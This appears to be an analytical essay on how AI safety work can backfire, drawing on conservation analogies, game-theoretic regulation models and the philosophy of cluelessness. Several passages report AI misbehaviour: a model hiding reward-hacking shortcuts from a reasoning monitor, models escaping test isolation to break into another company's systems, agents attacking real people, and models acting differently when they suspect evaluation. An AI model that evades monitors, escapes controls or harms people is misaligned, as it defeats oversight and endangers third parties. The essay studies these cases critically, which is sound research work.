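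Another commenter distrusted arguments of this form, in which a plainly good change becomes bad because of how people will respond to it. Dai replied that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. That is a fair answer to the general objection, but it doesn't show how likely the bad response is in each case, which nobody has measured.

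If Dai is right, a project can also go from helpful to harmful while it is under way. Research on an obscure problem may be valuable until leaders start to take it seriously, and harmful afterwards if other problems remain hidden. An organisation would then need to change direction just as its subject became popular, which few are inclined to do.

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* gives examples of neglected problems, including that people tend to overlook risks when trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems will be poor at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research. A sceptic suspected that researchers neglect many such problems for good reason. If the problems that are easy to see are also the important ones, following Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from them.

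### False assurance

In the example above, the fix at least solves the visible problem. One commenter was more worried that such fixes often make the hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. People can reward only the answers that look good to them, so a model may learn to hide its faults instead of correcting them.

Google measured a reversal of this kind, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Developers often let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model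 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to

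126 × 0.364 = 46.

The problem had grown, and silent shortcuts had become about four times as common. But someone who monitored only the words used in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The experiment was also small and was not part of training any model that Google released. It shows that a penalty can make a fault harder to see, but not how often safety work has this effect or whether it has led to harm outside a laboratory.

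For this to cause harm outside the laboratory, people would also have to trust the result and relax. *Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings about backfires in AI safety, includes one from Karnofsky. He says that a method for detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers might work fairly well, but lead people to think the problem is closer to being solved than it is and move on to other things. Google has instead treated this result as a warning, and cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

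### Displacing a better approach

Karnofsky also points out that a promising method can do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have tried something else. If the method fails and the alternative would have worked, the loss could be enormous, even though the method did no direct damage.

Suppose a new project has a 10% chance of solving an important problem, and a neglected alternative would have had a 15% chance. If the project has a probability q of displacing the alternative, the chance of a solution changes by roughly

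10 − 15q

percentage points. The project does harm on balance only if q is above two thirds. This is plausible if a single company can use only one method in its next model, but much less so if many teams with separate funding are at work. A project may also bring new people into the field, some of whom go on to try the alternative.

AI researchers seldom learn what an abandoned approach would have achieved, so estimates of how much was lost by abandoning it are almost entirely guesswork. Managers who stocked lakes with opossum shrimp could at least learn from the lakes where stocking failed.

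### Weak safety standards

Regulation can weaken a company's reasons to invest in safety if it makes another company responsible. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this possibility with game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, such as a firm that adapts it for hospitals. Both can invest in the product's performance and in its safety. The game runs as follows:

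1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer chooses how much to invest, or drops out.
3. The specialist sees the developer's choice and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product earns more revenue the better and safer it is, and the two companies share the revenue.

In the simplest example, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². Adding x therefore brings a company x/2 − x², which is highest at x = 0.25. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5. The developer receives half the revenue from that safety and pays for its own share of the work, for a profit of

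0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least f. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all of f, and the developer collects f/2 at no cost. The developer prefers this whenever f/2 is more than 0.1875, that is, when f is above 0.375.

A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore backfires. The product would have reached 0.5 without the rule, but the developer now leaves the work to the specialist, who does only what the law requires. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, while one somewhat above 0.5 raises safety even if it applies to the specialist alone. Adding a minimum for the developer prevents it from leaving all the work to the specialist:

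| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.30 for the developer, 0.60 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
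| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in the market because it still profits from performance. If the minimum were above 0.75, the specialist would quit unless the developer invested more.

Both companies earn more in the last two rows than they would without regulation. They might like to promise each other to invest more in safety, but the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking its promise. The developer knows this, so it also holds back on safety investment. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other to invest.

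Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires in every game of this type if costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the standard. In the researchers' simulations, standards could still backfire when the companies negotiated how to split the revenue. Regulating only the developer never backfired.

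The result is proved only within the model, and no data from real regulation support it yet. The model has no competing developers, and it assumes the specialist can make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. A firm that writes software for hospitals may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from the AI model it builds on. The result also requires a market that already pays for some safety, because a rule can't lower safety that starts at zero. Customers will pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The model is therefore a better guide to ordinary product safety than to catastrophic risk.

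### Political polarisation

Regulation also needs political support, and campaigning for it can reduce that support. Karnofsky thinks advocates can turn people against them more easily in AI than in global health, because some coalition wants the exact opposite of almost any AI proposal. Some people would spend less on fighting malaria, but hardly anyone wants more of the disease. If one party adopts an AI safety measure, the party's opponents may come to see resisting AI regulation as part of their identity. They might then reject even mild measures they would once have accepted.

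Karnofsky's evidence is anecdotal. He has heard many stories about people who did good safety work but annoyed somebody important. The stories make the mechanism believable, but they can't show how often advocacy loses more support than it gains.

Karnofsky also doubts that advocates can avoid the problem by giving governments more options. In the conservation examples, keeping an option open was valuable because the same managers, or others with similar aims, would later decide whether to use it. But a power to restrict AI companies may pass to politicians whose aims are very different from the campaigners'. Advocates who cannot predict who will use the power also cannot tell whether creating it will do more good than harm.

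### Loss of control against concentration of power

Some measures could reduce one danger from AI by increasing another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, described the main example to Wiblin in a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. Many people who fear losing control of AI want only a few developers to build the most advanced systems. Racing may make developers careless, and two leaders could agree to slow down more easily than ten. A government could also supervise two more easily. But a few people would then control an extremely powerful technology, and Toner says such concentrations of power have usually turned out badly for everyone else.

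Wiblin observed that the choice depends heavily on how likely each danger is, and that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a policy halves that chance but adds five percentage points to the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the original chance of losing control is p percent, the total risk changes by

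5 − p/2

percentage points. Someone who puts p at 50 expects the policy to lower the total by 20 points, while someone who puts it at 0.1 expects an increase of almost five. The sign changes at 10%, well inside the range of expert opinion.

The two outcomes may not be equally bad. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a human takeover is probably less likely than an AI takeover, but would be just as bad and perhaps worse, because people can be vindictive and some enjoy others' suffering. If a human takeover were twice as bad, the policy would have to prevent twice as much loss of control to be worthwhile, and its sign would change at 20%.

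Export controls on computer chips raise a similar problem. Wiblin suggested that the United States could exploit other countries if almost all the computing power for AI were located there, and Toner thought this was probably right.

Wiblin and Toner both favour looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Methods for finding hidden goals in an AI system are a good candidate, since they could reveal a goal that emerged by accident or a secret loyalty that an employee had planted. Toner also recommends that companies disclose more about their systems, that governments hire more technical experts, and that both prepare better defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks. Wiblin thinks most technical safety research either reduces both risks or reduces one without affecting the other. But he has also said that a group planning a coup might use alignment research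 to make its AI systems more obedient. Research that makes AI follow instructions may therefore add more to the risk of a coup than research that makes AI easier to inspect.

Toner does not think either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible will solve the problem. If people consider concentration necessary, she wants them to explain how they would undo it afterwards. A way to undo it, like a way to remove an introduced predator, will be much easier to arrange in advance.

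### The case for trying anyway

One reply to all these worries is an analogy with an unfamiliar board game. Two equally skilled teams have an hour before the game starts, and one studies the rules and plans while the other watches television. The planners may choose a poor strategy, and they have no feedback yet, but most people would still bet on them. By the same reasoning, people who think ahead about the dangers of AI should on average do better than people who don't.

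The comparison makes a convincing case for thinking ahead, but a weaker one for everything safety organisations do. Studying the rules of a board game doesn't change them or help the other team, whereas publishing a technique, funding a company or lobbying a government changes what everyone else does. The managers whose stocking of lakes with shrimp backfired had also planned ahead, and they had a real success to copy.

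Some safety work nevertheless has few obvious ways to do harm. In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model, and the model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. It is hard to see how learning to prevent such errors could do comparable damage. People disagree about how much safety work is like this. Defenders of the field tend to put most technical research in this category and are less sure about policy work.

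A list of possible harms also can't show that they outweigh the benefits. Counting pathways gives strong and weak ones equal weight, as does scoring a food web from signs alone. And the pathways can't all apply in full to the same project. False assurance is a danger when a fix fails, while Dai's argument applies when it succeeds, so adding the two harms would overstate the total.

Another defence is that the field can learn from its mistakes, and that the lessons may matter more than the damage so far. This is possible, but only if somebody notices the mistakes in time, and people still disagree years later about whether an early decision such as funding OpenAI did more good than harm.

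*Quotes* accepts that a project may avoid every harm on the list, but asks whether the project's supporters have allowed for harms and benefits that nobody has thought of yet. It also doubts that anyone can weigh even the known effects precisely enough to judge, without making an arbitrary choice, whether a project is good on balance.

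## Can one choose between actions when their net effects cannot be estimated?

The usual advice to someone who cannot measure an action's effects is to make a best guess and choose the option with the highest expected value. This is harder when the effects include everything the action will ever cause. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no idea which of two actions would have the better total consequences.

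Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with the trivial case of stopping on your way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays both of you and several drivers by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom that day and, for some couples, which child they conceive. Those children will do things that other children would not have done, and the differences spread for thousands of years.

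Greaves shows that the later effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose helping the woman is worth +1 and has 10,000 later effects, each independently as likely to be +1 as −1. Their total is zero on average, but it is typically about +80 or −80. The chance that helping does more good than harm is then only 50.4%.

Greaves does not find this troubling, because the expected value of helping is still +1. For any story in which helping leads to a tyrant's birth, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If you have no evidence favoring either story, you should give them the same probability, and their effects cancel out. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness.

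In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons on both sides, so we cannot treat the unknown effects as symmetrical. Much AI safety work is like this, including training chatbots with human feedback. Greaves considers this kind of cluelessness a real problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that cluelessness is more problematic than she believes.

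### One guess or a range of guesses

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrates the problem with two charities, one that hands out bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Nets look far better at first. But saving lives also affects population growth, which might speed up technological progress or use up resources. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give the example invented values:

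| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If you pay for wishes, resources have a 30% chance of running out, and the donation is worth

1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6.

If you pay for nets, suppose the chance p could be anything from 20% to 80%. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but nets could then never be better than wishes for future people.) Nets are worth

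10 + (1 − p) × 50 − p × 100 = 60 − 150p,

which runs from +30 down to −60. They beat wishes if p is below 36%.

You would buy nets if you put p at 35% and grant wishes if you put it at 37%, and the evidence doesn't favour either figure. This is a difficulty for the standard reply to cluelessness, which is that you have to choose anyway and so should use the most reasonable value of p. Ecologists face a similar problem when they draw unknown interaction strengths at random, because the chance of a backfire depends on which distribution they draw from.

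Imprecise probabilities avoid the arbitrary choice by keeping every probability distribution the evidence allows. Under a common decision rule called maximality, A is better than B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in this set. Here the distributions disagree, so neither charity is better and the rule permits both. They aren't equally good either. If they were, granting one more wish would make the wish charity better, but its value would then be 7, which is still within the range of +30 to −60 for nets. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this rule is in tension with many of the priorities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

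### The argument from unawareness

The charity example at least lists the possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that people are unaware of many outcomes that matter, and have only a coarse idea of the rest. The argument has three premises:

1. An impartial altruist counts the consequences for everybody, anywhere and at any time. To prefer A to B on those grounds, it is not enough that A seems sensible. You need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
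2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no reason to expect this, and any precise figure or best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions.

So nobody has, on balance, an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, since people can still act out of honesty or compassion, or for the sake of those close to them. But they can't justify AI safety work by claiming that it improves the world as a whole.

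DiGiovanni supports the third premise with an example about AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. It divides the long-run future into four kinds. The research changes the probability of each, and the net effect is the sum of these changes multiplied by the value of each future:

| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
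|---|---|---|---|
| Led by rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Led by benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Led by malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both versions, the research succeeds in making an AI takeover two percentage points less likely. The versions differ only in the value of a future led by benevolent humans, and the research's net effect becomes negative when that value falls below 1.42. This threshold is about twice the value of the future under rogue AI, because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to benevolent human rule. In other versions, DiGiovanni changes the sign by assuming that the research makes a takeover more likely, or that different futures replace the prevented takeovers.

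DiGiovanni calls the ranges behind these figures "wild guesses", and the conclusion depends on how wide they are. Many people would deny that a future under rogue AI could be worth 0.7 on this scale. If that future were worth nothing, the research would do good in both versions. DiGiovanni thinks the future might be worth something because humans may be less cooperative than AI systems, or more stubborn about philosophy. The example shows how a project can achieve its aim and still have an uncertain sign, but it doesn't show that every reasonable person must accept such wide ranges.

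### Four objections

One objection, which extends Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness, is that undiscovered effects should cancel out in expectation if nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect should change your view of what else is undiscovered, so the remaining effects no longer cancel out in expectation. For example, if you learn that campaigning for the welfare of AI systems could make people sympathetic to an AI that wants to seize power, you should perhaps become more pessimistic about the campaign's undiscovered effects. A critic can answer that this only produces a new best guess, so DiGiovanni also needs to claim that nothing determines how much your view should change.

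Other critics think that intuitions about what is best need only be slightly better than chance to guide choices. Karnofsky's near-even odds for safety projects are a best guess of this kind. DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are even that good. Successful near-term forecasts are weak evidence that they are, and biases could make them worse than chance, for instance if people mostly notice considerations they find interesting. Without feedback, it is hard to tell a hunch that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 49% of the time.

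A third objection is that the argument would also apply to ordinary decisions. Nobody can model all the consequences of changing jobs, yet people choose between jobs sensibly. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. In ordinary decisions, people understand the main mechanisms and have seen similar choices turn out well, so different assumptions about the missing details rarely change which option looks better. This seems right about jobs, but it leaves the boundary vague. Whether a ten-year plan to regulate AI is more like choosing a job or shaping the far future is a matter of judgement.

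The last objection is that someone who refuses to rank options can make trades that leave them worse off. If they consider neither A nor B better, they might swap A for B and later swap B for a slightly worse version of A. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes each choice should depend only on what lies ahead. Someone who remembers starting with A can refuse the second swap.

### Ruling out the worst options

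In August 2026, an online forum for effective altruists published selected replies to DiGiovanni during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the accompanying competition received 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This outcome is weak evidence for DiGiovanni's argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

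Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that even the maximality rule supports some preferences. Suppose you know so little about a claim X that your probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 people if X is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet beats the certain option under every distribution, because either bet might have less than a 1% chance of paying off. But under each distribution, at least one of the bets saves 50 or more people in expectation, so the certain option is never the best of the three.

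Now let a fair coin choose between the bets. Whatever the probability p of X, the expected number of people saved is

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100 × (1 − p) = 50.

The coin toss beats the certain option under every distribution, so an impartial altruist has reason to prefer one action to another. Thornley adds that, more generally and under standard mathematical assumptions, if an action is best under no distribution in the set, some random mixture of actions beats it under all of them. Thornley therefore recommends avoiding such actions and choosing one that is the single best under at least one distribution. In practice, this means picking a distribution from the set and maximising expected value under it, which is close to the standard reply.

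Clifton called the argument neat but thought that being best under one distribution was very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. Clifton also doubted that anyone should have to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin lands, you are left with one of the bets, and the rule doesn't rank either bet above saving one person for certain.

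Identifying the actions to avoid is also hard. Thornley suggested comparing an action with its close neighbours. A $5 donation to the wish charity, for example, could hardly be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that all three might be equally good, so $5 could still be joint best, and Thornley accepted that the test fails. The coin toss shows that one action can be preferable to another, but it doesn't help someone choose between the AI company and the campaign, since each may be best under some distribution.

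### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second prize, argues against the maximality rule itself. Suppose an action would probably save many people from a lifetime of torture, but one distribution in the set implies that it would instead add a nanosecond of torture. Under maximality, that single distribution prevents the action from being better than doing nothing. If slight evidence then ruled out that distribution, the action would immediately become strictly better. Vinding finds both verdicts implausible and thinks that justification comes in degrees, so one option can be more justified than another.

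One of Vinding's illustrations scores an action against doing nothing, if its expected value could be positive or negative:

(lowest expected value + highest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

The score approaches 1 as the possible losses approach zero, and it is 0 if the range is evenly balanced between gains and losses. A project with a certain benefit of 10 and further effects anywhere between −1,000 and +1,000 scores 0.01. Greater uncertainty gradually weakens the case for the project but does not eliminate it.

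The score is only as reliable as the ends of the range. If the two results in the AI control example were the lowest and highest, the research would score

(−0.0122 + 0.0058) ÷ (0.0058 + 0.0122) = −0.36.

But if a future led by benevolent humans could be worth up to 3 instead of 2, the highest net effect rises to +0.0158 and the score to +0.13. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the limit should be 2 and not 3. Clifton and DiGiovanni both worry that the ends of such ranges are too vague for the scores to guide anyone.

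To compare two actions, Vinding tentatively suggests preferring the one whose range has the higher midpoint, when neither is better under every distribution. Clifton objected that the answer could change if the same background consequences were added to both. Vinding confirmed this with an example that uses four distributions:

| Option | Expected value under each distribution | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
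| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

Under each distribution, the background changes the value of A and B by the same amount, yet the preferred option switches from A to B. Vinding is not sure this is a defect and notes that maximality wouldn't rank A and B in either case. Still, a rule needs a better defence than that if an unrelated event in a distant galaxy can change which of two AI policies it favours. Vinding offers the formulas only as examples, and other graded rules might avoid the problem. The essay recommends doing research to improve the estimates and building up money and skills for later use, though DiGiovanni doubts that even these have a clear sign.

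### Setting aside what one cannot weigh

Many people deal with cluelessness by ignoring the effects they cannot weigh. Kollin and colleagues turn this habit into a rule called bracketing, which has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately, set aside anyone for whom the options cannot be compared, and compare the options for everyone else. In top-down bracketing, we find the largest groups of people for whom the total effects can be compared, and favour an option if it is better for every one of these groups. In the charity example, both versions set aside future people and favour nets, which benefit one child by 10 units, over wishes, which benefit the other child by 1.

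Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can lead to different choices. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit. Option B gives Bob 20 and takes 10 from Cara if X is true, but gives Cara 20 and takes 10 from Bob if X is false. Nobody has any idea how likely X is. B is worth 10 in total either way, but it could be good or bad for Bob and for Cara. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Bob and Cara aside and choose A for Ann's sake. Under top-down bracketing, we compare the totals for all three people and choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can favor an option that is certain to be worse in total.

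An essay written under the name Impartial Partially, which also shared second prize, defended the bottom-up version. It argued that reasons to help come from individuals, and that Ann is the only one with a clear complaint. DiGiovanni became somewhat more sympathetic to this view. Mogensen thought it was hard to decide who counts as the same person when an action changes who will be born.

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices, which prevents people from trading in circles at a loss. Bracketing also has a more practical problem, because it gives no answer when comparable groups conflict. In Clifton's example, eating less meat may spare farmed animals but increase the suffering of wild ones. DiGiovanni expects such conflicts to be common, because even bed nets will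 benefit some people in the far future and harm others.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future. Bracketing doesn't necessarily rule out AI safety work, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. But the work would at least clearly have to benefit those people on net, and some of its possible harms, such as those from speeding up AI, would fall on them too.

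### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests several responses to cluelessness in computer simulations. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay and its code. The person who entered it in a competition chose the line of criticism from several that the model proposed, and reproduced the results. The essay did not reach the judges' shortlist.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times between a safe option worth nothing and ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. Each time it tries a project, it receives a noisy report of the project's value. Three agents averaged the following totals over 300 runs:

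| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Has one probability distribution and acts on it | 661 |
| Has a range and picks at random among the options that no other clearly beats | 670 |
| Has the same range and stays with the safe option unless a project is better under every distribution | 0 |

The last agent never acted because its range was too wide for any project to look clearly good, and without acting it never gathered the evidence that would have narrowed the range. A passive manager who never runs a pilot is in the same position. The second agent also declined to rank options it couldn't compare, but it learned enough from choosing at random to reduce eleven live options to one.

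The essay concedes that this advantage depends on feedback. In another simulation, an agent chose once and never learned the result. Over 200,000 trials, following an arbitrary best guess did no better than tossing a coin. For such choices, *The Learning Trap* accepts DiGiovanni's view that the options are incomparable.

The third simulation concerns an agent with a familiar option worth 1 per step and an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar option turns out to be worth 2 per step, a gain of 1. Otherwise the agent suffers a one-off harm c and returns to the familiar option. Over T steps, exploring is better if

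p × T > (1 − p) × c,

so p must exceed roughly c/(c + T). With c at 50, the essay gives these thresholds:

| Number of steps | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 15% and 90%. With 500 steps left, exploring is better for every value of p in that range, so even the maximality rule favours it. The essay concludes that people can sometimes compare policies, such as exploring and then adapting, when they cannot compare single actions.

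DiGiovanni replied that the argument from unawareness is not an argument for inaction, because it gives no impartial reason to prefer either action or inaction. People may have other reasons for what they do. DiGiovanni added that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine an action's sign. In the simulation, one visit reveals everything that matters. Nobody knows T, and if it could be anything from 10 to 500, the threshold could be anything from 9% to 84%, so the agent can no longer tell whether exploring is better.

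The model also assumes that the harm is bounded and that the agent can retreat. With 500 steps, raising c from 50 to 5,000 raises the threshold from 9% to 91%. If a bad result also destroys the familiar option, the agent loses that income for the rest of the period, and exploring is better only if p exceeds

(c + T) ÷ (c + 2T).

This is more than one half however long the horizon is. With c at 50 and T at 500 it is 52%, so an agent who puts p between 15% and 90% again cannot choose. The simulation therefore supports trying a research method that a team can drop after a bad result much more than it supports deploying an AI system that nobody could switch off.

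## Which conservation procedures can AI safety strategy use?

Conservation managers who don't know whether an intervention will help or harm can often find out by trying it, observing the result and acting again. AI safety work allows this too, over weeks or months. For example, a company can check whether a new monitor catches more misbehaviour, and replace it if it doesn't. Nobody can do this for effects a century away, so these procedures can show only whether an action does good or harm during the period in which people observe its effects.

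AI safety strategy can use six conservation procedures, at least in part. Companies, governments and researchers already recommend some of them for AI, while others are inferences from the conservation record.

| Procedure | Condition it needs | Does AI strategy meet it? | Who recommends it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the pathways that could reverse the sign | People can foresee the main responses | Partly | Companies, for training runs; an inference for safety projects |
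| Find the measurement that would settle the sign | The sign depends on something people can measure in time | For some technical work, seldom for policy | Researchers, for safety tests; otherwise an inference |
| Try the action small, with a comparison | The trial resembles the full action, and its effects stay inside it | For some uses of a model, not for most laws | Companies, for small trials; the comparison group is an inference |
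| Fix indicators, a stopping rule and who may invoke it | Harm shows early, and somebody has the power and the motive to stop | Companies can halt their own models fast but may notice or decide late | Governments, companies and researchers |
| Take reversible steps first | People can undo the first step and learn from it | For hosted models, not for published ones | Companies, for staged access; hosting before publishing is an inference |
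| Count the cost of waiting | Somebody can estimate what a delay loses and what it teaches | Only roughly | Companies, for cyber defence; otherwise an inference |

### Listing the pathways

Before acting, managers can list each way the action might do more harm than good. On Maria Island, a government report correctly named the seabirds that would suffer, but the release went ahead anyway. A list helps only if its writers can foresee the main responses to the action and someone must address the risks it lists before the work starts.

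AI developers have begun to write such documents about training. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, and the term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

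These documents are about the danger of the AI system. The idea of writing one about a safety measure is an inference from conservation cases like Macquarie Island, where the remedy needed its own risk assessment. For a new method of detecting whether an AI is scheming, the entries might include developers relaxing too early, or training their models until the detector no longer fires. An entry that nobody can check is unlikely to change a decision, so the team could write beside each one what it would expect to see if that harm were happening. If developers were training their models to evade the detector, for example, its alarms would become rarer while other evidence of misbehaviour did not.

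Any list of ways AI safety work could backfire will be incomplete. In 2026, tests meant to measure how dangerous AI systems are caused harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during cybersecurity tests, the company's models bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. Karnofsky, Toner and Dai had by then described many ways safety work could backfire, but their remarks in *Quotes* include nothing like this. The tests may still have done more good than harm, since developers learned how the models behave before millions of people used their successors.

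### Measuring what decides the sign

In the island example, a survey of nests could rule out a backfire without counting the rabbits. The procedure requires a quantity that determines the sign of the effect and that people can measure before they decide.

Experiments can seldom settle whether an AI policy does good or harm. Whether a measure that concentrates AI in few hands does good, for example, may depend on whether the chance of losing control of AI is above or below 10%, and no experiment will settle that soon. Technical projects are easier to test. Google compared how often its model took shortcuts without mentioning them in its written reasoning, with and without a penalty on that reasoning, and found that the penalty hid the shortcuts.

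For many safety projects, what matters most is how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. This has become harder to measure because models can treat a situation as a possible test. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's stricter measure counts only transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. That share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

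A simple calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but never in those where it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 43% of runs, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57%, where the rate is

0.02 ÷ 0.57 = 3.5%.

If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, the rate in the rest is

0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 50%.

That is the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, and then the rate is 2% everywhere. The same test result could therefore come from a fairly safe model or a very dangerous one. Testers could tell them apart by measuring how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

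The error can also run the other way, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse in a test than in use. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

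Nest surveys don't have this difficulty, since birds don't respond to the purpose of a count. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Measurements that could show today whether an intervention helps or harms may not be available for the next generation of models.

### Small trials

The AI case most like a good pilot took place inside OpenAI. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. They saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It used those failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. A small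 group of users had found a problem while the company could still correct it. But OpenAI made several changes at once and describes no comparison group, so the episode is poor evidence about which changes helped.

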